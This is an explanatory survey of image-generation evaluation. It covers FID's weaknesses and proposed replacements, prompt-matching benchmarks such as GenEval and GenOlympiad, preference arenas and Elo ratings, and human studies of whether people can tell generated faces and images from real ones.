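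Generated images can have a lower FID than real photographs because FID compares only summary statistics, which always differ slightly between two batches of real photographs. Training pushes a generator towards the statistics of the training set, and developers often report the version with the lowest FID. A generator that copied the whole training set would score zero. Similarly, a polling firm can balance a panel by age and income until it matches the national averages more closely than a random sample would. A lower FID therefore doesn't mean that generated images look more realistic than photographs.

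People can still see a difference between generated images and real photographs. Yang and colleagues showed 17 people pairs of grids, each with nine images from one ImageNet class, and asked which grid looked more realistic. In comparisons with real photographs, every generator lost more often than it won. The group was small, but the result fits other evidence that a low FID doesn't guarantee realism.

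Some of that evidence comes from training generators directly on FID. This had been impractical because a reliable score needs tens of thousands of images, and a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Yang and colleagues maintained running averages of the feature statistics over many batches but adjusted the generator using only the current batch. This cut the FID of one small generator from 3.31 to 0.81.

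The generator's pictures improved, but the team got better ones by training the same generator on features from SigLIP 2, a newer network. Objects had better structure, even though FID rose to 7.71. The team then deliberately over-optimized the generator for the Inception-based scores. It reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, slightly better than the leading scores of 2022 and 2023, but its images had obvious flaws and unnatural colours.

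### Where FID breaks down

FID is biased upwards in small samples. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them add to the distance. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared batches of real CIFAR images with each other, so the true distance was zero. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per batch and 1.99 with 25,000. Scores from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable. A corrected version called FID∞ computes FID at 15 sample sizes between 5,000 and 50,000 and extrapolates to an infinite sample.

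Image resizing can also change the score. On a set of face photographs, Stein and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for StyleGAN2-ADA, while its developers reported 4.30. The whole difference came from how each team shrank the real photographs to 256 pixels. This difference is larger than the improvement on ImageNet from MAR-H to GenFirst, though the two image sets aren't directly comparable.

A deeper problem is that FID's features come from a network trained to recognise ImageNet's classes. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced FID. In portraits, these were typically outside the face, and in pictures of bedrooms they were usually on a single object. These regions matched whichever ImageNet class the network gave the highest probability. A generator could therefore get much better at drawing eyes with little effect on its FID.

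FID also uses only averages and covariances, which very different sets can share. For example, a set of values split evenly between −1 and 1 has the same average and spread as a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1. Chen adjusted 512 images of random noise until their feature statistics were close to those of real photographs. The results still looked like noise, but had a better FID than 512 held-out photographs (24.7 against 58.6). Both scores are high because the batches are small. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such images, so this weakness matters most when someone optimises for the score.

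A single score can't distinguish between a generator whose images are unrealistic and one whose images are too similar to each other. *Precision* and *recall* are meant to do so. Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of some real image, and recall is the share of real images whose features lie close to those of some generated image. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.60 for SiT, a relative of diffusion models, compared with 0.75 and 0.66 for held-out photographs. SiT's images therefore stayed closer to typical photographs but covered less of their variety. SiT's higher precision doesn't mean that its images look more real than photographs, and neither would a low FID.

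### The human study by Stein and colleagues

To find out whether FID tracks realism, Stein and colleagues asked people to judge images from 41 generators. Thirteen of the generators made CIFAR-10 images, 11 made ImageNet images, 9 made faces and 8 made bedrooms. The team recruited 1,036 people online, all fluent in English and with a college education, and at least 25 of them judged each generator.

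Each participant saw images from only one generator, mixed with real photographs from its training set. They practised on 40 images and then judged 200 more, one at a time and without a time limit. They knew that exactly half were real, learned the correct answer after every choice, and earned a small bonus each time they were right. The study collected over 207,000 judgements, not counting practice.

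The researchers measured the *human error rate*, the share of images that people classified wrongly. A rate of 50% would mean people did no better than guessing. Only some of the CIFAR-10 generators came close to 50%.

If FID measured realism well, people would have made more mistakes on generators with a lower FID. Stein and colleagues found a strong correlation of this kind only on CIFAR-10. With only 8 to 13 generators per set, a correlation must reach roughly 0.55 to 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the result for any single set is weak evidence. It is more convincing that GANs often had a better FID than diffusion models, even though diffusion models fooled people significantly more often on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, and about equally often on faces.

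FID also rewards variety, which people judging one image at a time can't see, so the diffusion models might have scored worse because their images were more alike. The researchers checked this by separately measuring variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, for example, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, but the variety of its images was further from that of the training photographs. People also didn't tend to mistake unusual real photographs for fakes.

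Copying didn't explain the results on the larger images either. Most of the CIFAR-10 generators reproduced some training images almost exactly, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence of this on the other three sets. Three existing automatic tests for copying were unreliable, so the researchers recommend searching for copied images directly.

Stein and colleagues ran DiT twice on ImageNet, the second time with a setting that makes images more typical of their class and less varied. FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24, a score comparable to those of early GANs, but people made more mistakes in telling these images from real ones. The worse FID correctly reflected the lost variety. However, someone who wants to deceive needs only one convincing picture, so a model with a worse FID can be more useful for deception.

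### Proposed replacements

Some replacements for FID change its formula. The *Kernel Inception Distance* (KID) compares how similar pairs of images are within each set and across the two sets, without FID's Gaussian assumption or its bias in small samples. But when Stein and colleagues used the same recognition network for FID, FID∞ and KID, all three gave almost identical rankings of the generators. For ordinary generators, the choice of network seems to matter more than the formula.

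They recommend keeping the formula and replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from 142 million images without class labels. The resulting distances agreed much better with the human error rates. But they chose DINOv2 after comparing nine networks on the same generators, so its advantage might be smaller on new generators.

Yang and colleagues compute a score they call FDr⁶ using six networks, including Inception and DINOv2. For each network, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the held-out photographs' distance from it, then average the six ratios. The held-out photographs therefore score 1.

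| | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| SiT | 2.12 | 8.44 |
| MAR-H | 1.56 | 5.61 |
| Drift-L (latent version) | 1.53 | 10.92 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| pMF-H, trained on three of the networks | 0.77 | 1.89 |

No generator in the table scores better than real photographs on FDr⁶. MAR-H and Drift-L have almost the same FID, but Drift-L is about twice as far from real photographs on FDr⁶. The score of 1.89 probably overstates that generator's quality, because half of the networks used to compute it also guided the generator's training. In a smaller generator trained the same way, the ratio for CLIP, which was not used in training, fell from 23.3 to 9.8. The improvement therefore extends beyond the networks used in training, but it is much smaller than the FID suggests.

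Chen's alternative, ZID, combines six statistics. It repeatedly shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, and it can also show whether the generated images vary too little or too much. Unlike FID, ZID rated the noise images much worse than the held-out photographs, with scores of 17.2 and 0.86 respectively.

None of these replacements has displaced FID. In July, *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) still called it the most widely reported score despite "serious flaws". In October, *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) led its ImageNet results with an FID of 1.55. Researchers have tended to add other scores rather than replace it. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) lists FID, the Inception Score, precision and recall, among others. Its FID calculations use different versions of the Inception network for ImageNet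 and CIFAR-10. FID probably survives partly because a new generator needs an FID to be comparable with nearly a decade of earlier ones.

Text-to-image models can produce realistic and varied images that don't show what the user asked for. *EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024), a software library for evaluating these models, therefore combines FID, precision and recall with separate scores for how well each image matches its prompt.

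## Prompt-matching tests and rankings by human preference

FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so researchers use automatic tests to check this for text-to-image models. They also have people vote on pairs of images to find out which ones people prefer. Scores on the best-known automatic test have risen close to the maximum since 2023, but the best image model still fails about three quarters of the prompts on a much harder test from October 2026.

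### GenEval's short prompts

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, used 553 short prompts. They filled in templates at random from 80 everyday objects, 11 colours, the numbers two to four, and four relative positions. One template, for example, asks for two different objects in two different colours. Checking an image takes up to three steps:

1. An object detector called Mask2Former, trained on ordinary photographs, outlines every object it recognises.
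2. A program checks that the requested objects are there. It also counts them if the prompt gives a number, and compares the centres of their outlines if the prompt gives a position.
3. If the prompt gives a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose the best match from the 11 colours.

An image passes only if every detail is right. The overall score is the average of the pass rates on six tasks.

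To test the method, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 judgements of 1,200 images from online workers. The program agreed with people 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, an older method that uses CLIP to measure how similar an image is to its prompt, agreed with people 80% of the time overall but was 22 points behind the program on counting.

The best model in 2023, IF-XL, scored 0.61. No model in the study got relative positions right more than 15% of the time, or put two colours on the right objects more than 35% of the time. The table shows later scores from *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report by the developers of an open image generator.

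| Task | Prompts | FLUX.1 dev (2024) | GPT-Image-2 (2026) | HiDream-O1-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 80 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Colour | 94 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Position | 100 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Two colours | 100 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 553 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

At least two thirds of the rise from 0.61 to 0.90 came from positions and colour pairs, the two tasks on which models had scored lowest.

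### When the automatic judge goes out of date

The judge's own mistakes matter more as generators improve. Suppose it wrongly fails 10% of correct images and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones. If a share c of a generator's images is correct, the share of its failures that are really correct images is

0.1c / (0.1c + 0.9(1 − c))

If a judge is 90% accurate on both correct and incorrect outputs, the share of its failure verdicts that are wrong rises from 10% for a generator that is right half the time to 68% for one that is right 95% of the time. A perfect generator would score 0.90 with this judge, so small differences near the top could easily come from the judge rather than the generators.

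In *benchmark drift*, unlike in that example, the judge gets worse over time because it stays the same while the images change. Ghosh and colleagues already knew that their detector struggled with overlapping objects and clip art, and that holes in an object could confuse the colour check. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) add in *DynEval* that detectors often misjudge artistic styles that were rare or absent in their training pictures. A newer generator with a wider range of styles can therefore lose marks for correct images.

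GenEval 2, which Kamath and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the detector with a multimodal model that answers a question about the image for each requirement in the prompt. Its 800 prompts have varying numbers of requirements. The score uses the probability the model gives to each correct answer, and researchers average these probabilities in two ways. If they are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for a prompt with four requirements, the ordinary average is 0.70. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.52 because it penalises a single clear failure much more.

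Scores depend heavily on the choice of average. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports that FLUX.2-Klein-9B, an open generator, scored 79% with the ordinary average and 34% with the geometric mean. Checking each image and redrawing or editing it up to 32 times raised the 34% to 71% without changing the generator. A rising score can therefore reflect more attempts per prompt as well as better models.

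Researchers still use the original GenEval. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores it with the official detector. The Boogu developers report it only for continuity. An experimental version of their model scored 0.92, while the released version, which they consider stronger, scored 0.85. People liked GPT-Image-2 best of the six models the developers compared. The developers' table of 14 models ranks it second on GenEval, although they say it ranks only in the middle. DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, gives better evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and human preference, because GPT-Image-2 ranks 13th out of 17 on it.

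### GenOlympiad

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests what the best image models still can't do. Its 801 prompts cover nine abilities and average 199 words. Each prompt includes at least one requirement that is very hard to meet but easy to verify. One example is a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. Models usually draw convincing light and water but get the needle wrong.

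Another prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. The scoring works as follows:

1. A multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are visible. One wrong answer gives the image a score of zero.
2. For most of the hard questions, the system draws evidence on the image, such as a box around each die. Gemini checks whether the boxes are in the right place, and the system tries again if they aren't.
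3. An ordinary computer program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers on the dice.

The *strict* score is the percentage of tasks on which an image meets all the hard requirements. The *relaxed* score allows partial credit. An image with 23 dice that add up to 120 would get no credit under the strict rule but some under the relaxed one.

Drawing the evidence first makes the judge, Gemini, much more reliable. On 117 questions that needed this evidence, Gemini agreed with people 68% of the time when asked directly and 92% with the evidence. Over all 365 questions in the human check, which 41 people answered, agreement was 95%.

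The table gives strict scores, except in the last row, which gives relaxed scores. GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page with code that draws the picture, rather than generating an image directly. In the "rewritten" column, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 generated the image.

| Ability | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten | GPT-6 Astra, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
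| Text | 12 rhyming lines ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Instructions against common sense | A team celebrating its defeat | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbols | A molecule drawn from its written code | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge | Flags of countries | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Physical consistency | Water jets from different heights | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
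| Quantity and precision | Exactly 35 objects | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Space and 3D | Three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Hidden calculation | 23 dice adding up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Long-range consistency | The same clothes in every comic panel | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| **Overall, strict** | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |
| **Overall, relaxed** | | 40.0 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 56.1 |

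Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best of the image models, but its lead over some of them may be exaggerated. To keep only hard prompts, Hu and colleagues tested candidate prompts on five models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and dropped the ones that the five handled well. The researchers acknowledge that this tends to lower the five models' scores. Neither Nano Banana Pro nor Astra was among the five, so the selection doesn't explain why Astra did better than Nano Banana Pro.

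If the system can't reliably draw the evidence for an image, perhaps because objects overlap or are unrecognisable, it drops the task instead of counting a failure. This happens more often with weaker models, which may inflate their scores.

Much of the difficulty is in working out what to draw. Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score with the same image model. The gain was largest on hidden calculations, probably because a rewritten prompt can include the number on each die. The score fell by 6 points on space and 3D. PromptEnhancer, a model built to rewrite prompts, brought almost no improvement.

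Astra's code has a similar advantage, since a program can place exactly 35 objects as easily as five. Astra also had internet access, which could help with prompts about current facts. But GPT-4.1 rated its pictures less attractive, giving them 4.61 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

### The same models on the easy and the hard test

Six models appear both in GenOlympiad and in the Boogu developers' GenEval table.

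| | GenEval | GenOlympiad, strict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.89 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 2.2 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.83 | 12.4 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.66 | 3.5 |

Depending on the test, GPT-Image-2 could be described as almost perfect or as failing nine times out of ten. Each result depends on how hard the designers chose to make the test, so neither describes image generation in general. GenEval's short prompts were hard in 2023, while Hu and colleagues discarded prompts that current models could handle.

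Each test also misses some of the progress. FLUX.2 dev scores slightly higher than Nano Banana 2 on GenEval, but Nano Banana 2 scores over three times as high on GenOlympiad. FLUX.1 dev and FLUX.2 dev have the same strict score on GenOlympiad, although the newer model is far better at simple prompts. Someone tracking progress would need tests at several levels of difficulty, because the trend on a single test will be flat at first, steep for a year or two, and then flat again.

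A model can score low on GenOlympiad and still make pictures that look real. Most people might take an image for a photograph even if its compass needle points the wrong way, and someone who wants a fake portrait doesn't need a model that can draw 23 dice adding up to 131.

### ECHO: tests built from users' posts

Researchers wrote the GenEval templates and supplied the model prompts for GenOlympiad, so neither test shows what people ask for in practice. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes prompts from social media instead. Its system, ECHO, searches for posts about a newly released model, uses a language model to filter out irrelevant ones, and pieces together prompts that users spread over several replies or showed in screenshots.

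ECHO gathered over 31,000 prompts for OpenAI's 4o Image Gen from Twitter/X. The team removed weak examples by hand, leaving a test with 848 prompts for creating new images and 710 for changing an existing image. The test includes some tasks missing from earlier tests, such as translating the label on a product or making a receipt with a given total.

Users' complaints also led to new measurements. Many users said that 4o Image Gen gave pictures a yellow tint and changed people's faces. Ge and colleagues confirmed both complaints by comparing the colours and faces in the original and edited images. The same model was nearly perfect at writing text in images, so a single overall score would have hidden this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

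4o Image Gen came first of eight models on ECHO, but the choice of prompts probably helped it. As the researchers point out, people are more likely to post a model's successes than its failures. Trends also affect the sample, which has unusually many requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

The ranking depends on automatic judges too. Three multimodal models scored each image, and the team turned their scores into wins and losses between generators. When five people ranked the eight models' images for 200 prompts, the judges agreed with them only weakly. The best judge had a *Kendall correlation* of 0.117 with the people's rankings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Ignoring ties, the judge and the people put two images in the same order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging such a judge's scores over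 hundreds of prompts can still produce a sensible ranking, but only if its mistakes don't consistently favour certain models.

### Learned preference scores

Some researchers train a network to predict which images people will prefer. They collect people's choices between images made from the same prompt and train the network to score the chosen image higher. HPS v2, ImageReward and PickScore are widely used examples.

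*Guidance Matters* (2026) shows how such scores can go wrong. Most diffusion models use *guidance* to follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = without prompt + ω × (with prompt − without prompt)

Here ω is the guidance scale. If the predictions for one value are 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a scale of 5.5 gives 0.75 and a scale of 20 gives 2.2. Strong guidance makes the image match the prompt better, but too much produces glaring colours and visible faults.

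The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images of an astronaut on a horse at four guidance scales. The HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.60 at a scale of 20, even though the image got worse. ImageReward also gave higher scores to strongly guided images, while PickScore did not rise steadily with guidance. This is probably because people tend to like vivid colours, so a network trained on their choices learns to reward saturation, even at levels people would object to.

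This has probably made some published progress look larger than it was. *Guidance Matters* examines eight methods that change how guidance works. For each one, the researchers calculated the equivalent strength of ordinary guidance and used that as the comparison. All eight methods won less often in this comparison than in the usual one. The researchers had designed one of the eight themselves to raise preference scores without making better images.

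A judge trained on more careful ratings may avoid some of these problems. For *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba had 80 people from art academies rate images without knowing which model had made them, with at least three people reviewing each image. The judge they trained on these ratings scores 56 aspects of an image, and its ranking of models correlated at 0.92 with the experts' ranking. This is compatible with ECHO's weak result, because ranking models by their average over many images is much easier than ranking single images.

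GPT-Image-2 ranked first among 18 models with about 65 points out of 100, and Alibaba's best model ranked fifth. No model reached 44 points on physical logic, anatomy, animals, or contact between objects. If people notice such errors, they could recognize an image as generated.

### How preference arenas work

In an *arena*, people see two images made from the same prompt by unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena and Artificial Analysis run large public arenas. Only LMArena appears in the Boogu report. Boogu's developers had no access to that public platform and built a similar arena of their own.

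The team wrote 1,200 prompts in Chinese and English for realistic pictures, stylised art and images containing text. Voters could choose either image, "tie good" or "tie bad", and saw the models' names only after voting. The team collected over 4,000 votes on nine models. The resulting ratings had a correlation of 0.986 with LMArena's and put the models in the same order.

Arenas turn the votes into *Elo ratings*, a system originally used for chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

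1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10 to that power is 0.56, A should get 1/1.56, or about 64% of the votes. With a lead of 200 points, A should get about 76%, and with a lead of 400 points, about 91%.

The Boogu team calculated the ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. The models being rated don't all have to be compared equally often. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, those votes are evidence that A would usually beat C.

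Confirming a small lead takes many votes. Nine models form 36 pairs, so 4,000 votes average about 111 per pair. If A gets 64% of 111 votes, the 95% interval is roughly 55% to 73%, or a lead of 35 to 170 rating points. Combining results from all pairs narrows this range, but a lead of 10 or 20 points in an arena of this size would mean little.

### Who was ahead in 2026

In June 2026, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro were the top two in the Boogu arena, and GPT-Image-2 had the highest LMArena rating of the six models in the developers' comparison. OpenAI has since released GPT-Image-2.5. Hu and colleagues found that Nano Banana Pro, the best image model on GenOlympiad, ranked only in the middle of the field in three public arenas. Models with higher GenOlympiad scores generally had higher arena ratings, so Nano Banana Pro is an exception, but it shows that voters may not reward a model for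 meeting difficult requirements.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

Elo ratings show which models people prefer, but not how good the models are. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predictions about which model people will prefer. Two models that usually draw deformed hands could be 100 points apart, and so could two models that almost never do. No rating corresponds to a perfect image or a real photograph.

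The votes contain some of the information missing from the ratings. Voters can choose "tie good" when both images are good or "tie bad" when both are bad, but if both votes count as half a win for each model, as ties usually do, the rating doesn't reflect the difference. An arena could report the share of "tie bad" votes separately, or include real photographs in the comparisons.

A rating also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose model A gets 80% of the votes against model B on images with text, but only 40% on portraits. If half of the prompts ask for text and the rest for portraits, A gets 60% overall and leads by about 70 rating points. If only a tenth ask for text, A gets 44% and trails by about 42 points. The Boogu developers therefore also publish a rating for each category.

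Rankings also depend on who votes. Visitors to a public arena choose to be there, and they may differ from professional designers or from people scrolling through the news. They may not check every detail of a long prompt. If they like vivid colours, they may prefer an image that looks less like a photograph, so a high rating is poor evidence that a model can deceive people.

Votes on single images can't show whether a model keeps producing the same picture, so measuring variety takes a separate experiment with a precise question. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked people which of two sets of images was more varied. With four images per set, people gave the expected answer 30% of the time when the question was general, but 82.5% of the time when it named a feature to compare, such as colour.

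### Video

Arenas can compare video clips in the same way, and the ratings have the same limits. Automatic tests are harder to extend to video, because every frame can match the prompt while the clip as a whole is physically impossible. A cup might change shape when a hand passes in front of it, or a ball might fall at a constant speed. A program could check the ball's motion by tracking its position. Without air resistance, a dropped ball falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, then 15, 25 and 35 in the next three, so the distance grows by the same amount each time. If a fixed camera views the fall from the side, the test works without the scale of the picture. But it would cover only one law of physics in one kind of scene, and a clip of a ball falling in slow motion would also pass. The low scores for physical consistency on still images suggest that video generators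 can make many physical errors, but a viewer watching a speaker's face may never notice them.

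## Whether people can tell generated images, video and voices from real ones

Researchers use *discrimination tests* to measure whether generated media deceive people, which FID and arena votes can't show. Participants see or hear a mixture of real and generated items and say which is which. Published scores range from 96% correct to no better than guessing. Much of that range comes from the choice of items and the design of the test, not only from progress in the generators.

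### What counts as guessing

Headlines usually compare people's accuracy with 50%, the score of a coin toss. The comparison is fair only if half the items are generated and the score covers both kinds. Suppose a share p of the items is generated, and a participant who can't see any difference answers "generated" a share g of the time. The expected score is

p × g + (1 − p) × (1 − g)

When p is one half, this equals 50% for any g; otherwise it depends on g. PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't spot the difference* (2025) reports that a Microsoft quiz drew on a bank of 350 real photographs and 700 images from diffusion models. If the quiz showed them in that proportion, a player who always answered "generated" would score 67%, more than the players' actual 62%.

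Some reports give only the share of generated items that people caught. Random guessing would then score, on average, the same as the share of all items that people call fake. At the start of the largest experiment so far, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), people called 63% of images fake. Someone who labeled 63% of images fake at random would catch about 63% of the fakes.

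A measure called *d′* (d-prime) separates the ability to see a difference from the habit of suspicion:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of generated items that people call generated, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items they call generated. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 71% becomes 0.55 and 29% becomes −0.55. In the underlying model, every item gives a stronger or weaker impression of being artificial, and the participant answers "generated" when the impression passes some cut-off. d′ is the gap between the average impressions from generated and real items, in standard deviations.

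An unbiased observer who correctly identifies 71% of the fakes and 71% of the real photographs has a d′ of 0.55 + 0.55, or about 1.1. At 54% correct, d′ is about 0.2, and at 50% it is zero. Moving the cut-off changes the hit rate a lot but leaves d′ the same. With a d′ of 1.1, a suspicious person might catch 86% of the fakes but also distrust 49% of the real photographs, while a trusting person might catch 50% and distrust 13%. A newspaper could report that people catch 86% of fakes or 50%, although these two people are equally good at telling fakes from real photographs.

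### Generated faces from 2019 to 2022

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, tried to turn the discrimination test into a standard benchmark for image generators. For each generator, 30 Mechanical Turk workers judged 50 real and 50 generated images without a time limit. They were told about the even split and earned 2 cents for each correct answer. To qualify, workers had to correctly identify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the generated ones in a separate test, so they were better at the task than unscreened people.

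Four GANs were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The workers misjudged 3.8% of images in the test of WGAN-GP, 10.0% for BEGAN, 40.3% for ProGAN and 50.7% for StyleGAN. The separate error rates for real and generated faces give d′ values of about 3.7, 2.6, 0.5 and 0, so the workers could not tell StyleGAN's small faces from photographs. WGAN-GP, BEGAN and ProGAN all date from 2017, so generators of the same age could differ widely in how often they fooled people.

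For StyleGAN faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, from a different collection, the error rate was only 27.6% and d′ was about 1.2. These images have 256 times as many pixels as the smaller ones in which a flaw can show. The results at both sizes used *truncation*, a setting that makes a GAN's output more typical and less varied. Without it, the error rate on the large faces fell to 19.0%.

The same experiment is another reason to distrust FID as a guide to realism. StyleGAN's small faces fooled people most often but had by far the worst FID of the four models, at 131.7, compared with 2.5 for ProGAN.

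Zhou and colleagues also measured how long people need to see a face to tell whether it is real. Each face appeared for half a second at first, followed by patterned images. The exposure shortened after correct answers and lengthened after mistakes, until it settled where the worker was right about three quarters of the time. For StyleGAN's large face images, the average was 363 milliseconds with truncation and 241 without.

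Two years later, *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2021) showed 176 online workers pairs of faces side by side, one real and one synthetic. In some trials the workers had to pick the real face, and in others the synthetic one. Half of the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor, and half from an older method that stitches together parts of several real faces. At least ten people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

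Pairs make the task easier because the viewer can compare the two images. In standard signal detection theory, an unbiased observer with a d′ of 1.1 gets 71% right on single images but about 78% on pairs. The workers still did no better than chance. They averaged slightly below 50%, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so they may have been guessing. The researchers shrank every face to 300 by 400 pixels, which made the fakes harder to spot.

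Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, reached a similar conclusion about faces generated by StyleGAN2. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, participants found it nearly impossible to tell the synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic ones as more trustworthy.

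Later researchers called one version of this effect *AI hyperrealism*. People judge some AI faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than real human faces, according to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). This may be because synthetic faces look more average and familiar, which people take as a sign of a real person, as described in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Someone relying on that cue would score below 50% despite seeing a difference between the two kinds of face.

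By 2022, GANs could produce a plain portrait of a nonexistent person that most people couldn't identify as fake. A deepfake, however, needs to show a specific person. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to faces that the viewers already knew.

### Tests with diffusion models

Text-to-image models can put people into any scene, and the newer tests contain far more varied pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements in the Microsoft quiz, and 62% were correct. That is a d′ of 0.6 if observers are unbiased and half the images are generated. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) gives 63% for the generated images alone, so players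 seem to have been about equally accurate on real and generated ones.

A smaller survey from the University of Waterloo, *Can you tell AI-generated people from real ones?*, found a similar result. Its 260 participants each saw ten photographs of people from Google searches and ten pictures generated by Stable Diffusion or DALL-E, and they mistook the generated pictures for real ones nearly 40% of the time.

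Kamali and colleagues ran an experiment on a public website in 2024 with 50,444 participants. In its main phase, 37,568 of them judged 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and learned the correct answer each time. They correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones.

Two decisions by the researchers pushed those figures down. They selected the 450 images from more than 3,000 because none looked fake at first glance. They also left out of the analysis any image that over 90% of participants got right, which removed 68 generated images but only four real ones. If people averaged 94% on those 68, including them would raise the score on generated images from 76% to about 79%.

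Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found a much lower overall accuracy of 53.8%. On another public website, 165 people completed 233 rounds of 20 images each. The real pictures were captioned photographs of men and women from the web. Pavão gave each caption to Midjourney version 7 as a prompt, ran it several times and kept the most realistic result. The participants probably knew more about AI than most people, since Pavão recruited them through personal and professional networks.

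The table compares these results with two from *HYPE* and two from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025). In the 2025 study, one group judged everyday scenes and another judged what the researchers call special scenarios. The d′ values are calculated from published error rates that pool many people and images, so they probably understate how well a typical person can tell typical real and generated images apart.

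| Test | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HYPE*, StyleGAN, 64 pixels | 37.8% | 39.3% | 49.3% | 0.0 |
| *HYPE*, StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels | 71.6% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 1.2 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 26% | 75% | 1.3 |
| *Bridging the Gap*, everyday scenes | 58.3% | 20.0% | 69.2% | 1.1 |
| *Bridging the Gap*, special scenarios | 39.6% | 20.6% | 59.5% | 0.6 |
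| Pavão | 51.8% | 44.2% | 53.8% | 0.2 |

The special scenarios look much more deceptive than Pavão's portraits when measured by the share of fakes people caught, but less so when measured by d′. People in the special-scenarios test judged most images to be real, so they missed many fakes but also accepted nearly 80% of the real photographs.

### Why the results differ so much

Hand-picking images has a large effect on how often people recognise them as fake. Kamali and colleagues reused the prompts for 39 of their chosen images, making at least 11 more images from each prompt without selecting among them. The chosen images were harder to spot than 84% of the 482 new ones. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, people recognised the chosen image as fake 37% of the time. Of the 12 unselected images from the same prompt, they recognised the most convincing 42% of the time, the middle one 59% and the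 least convincing 83%.

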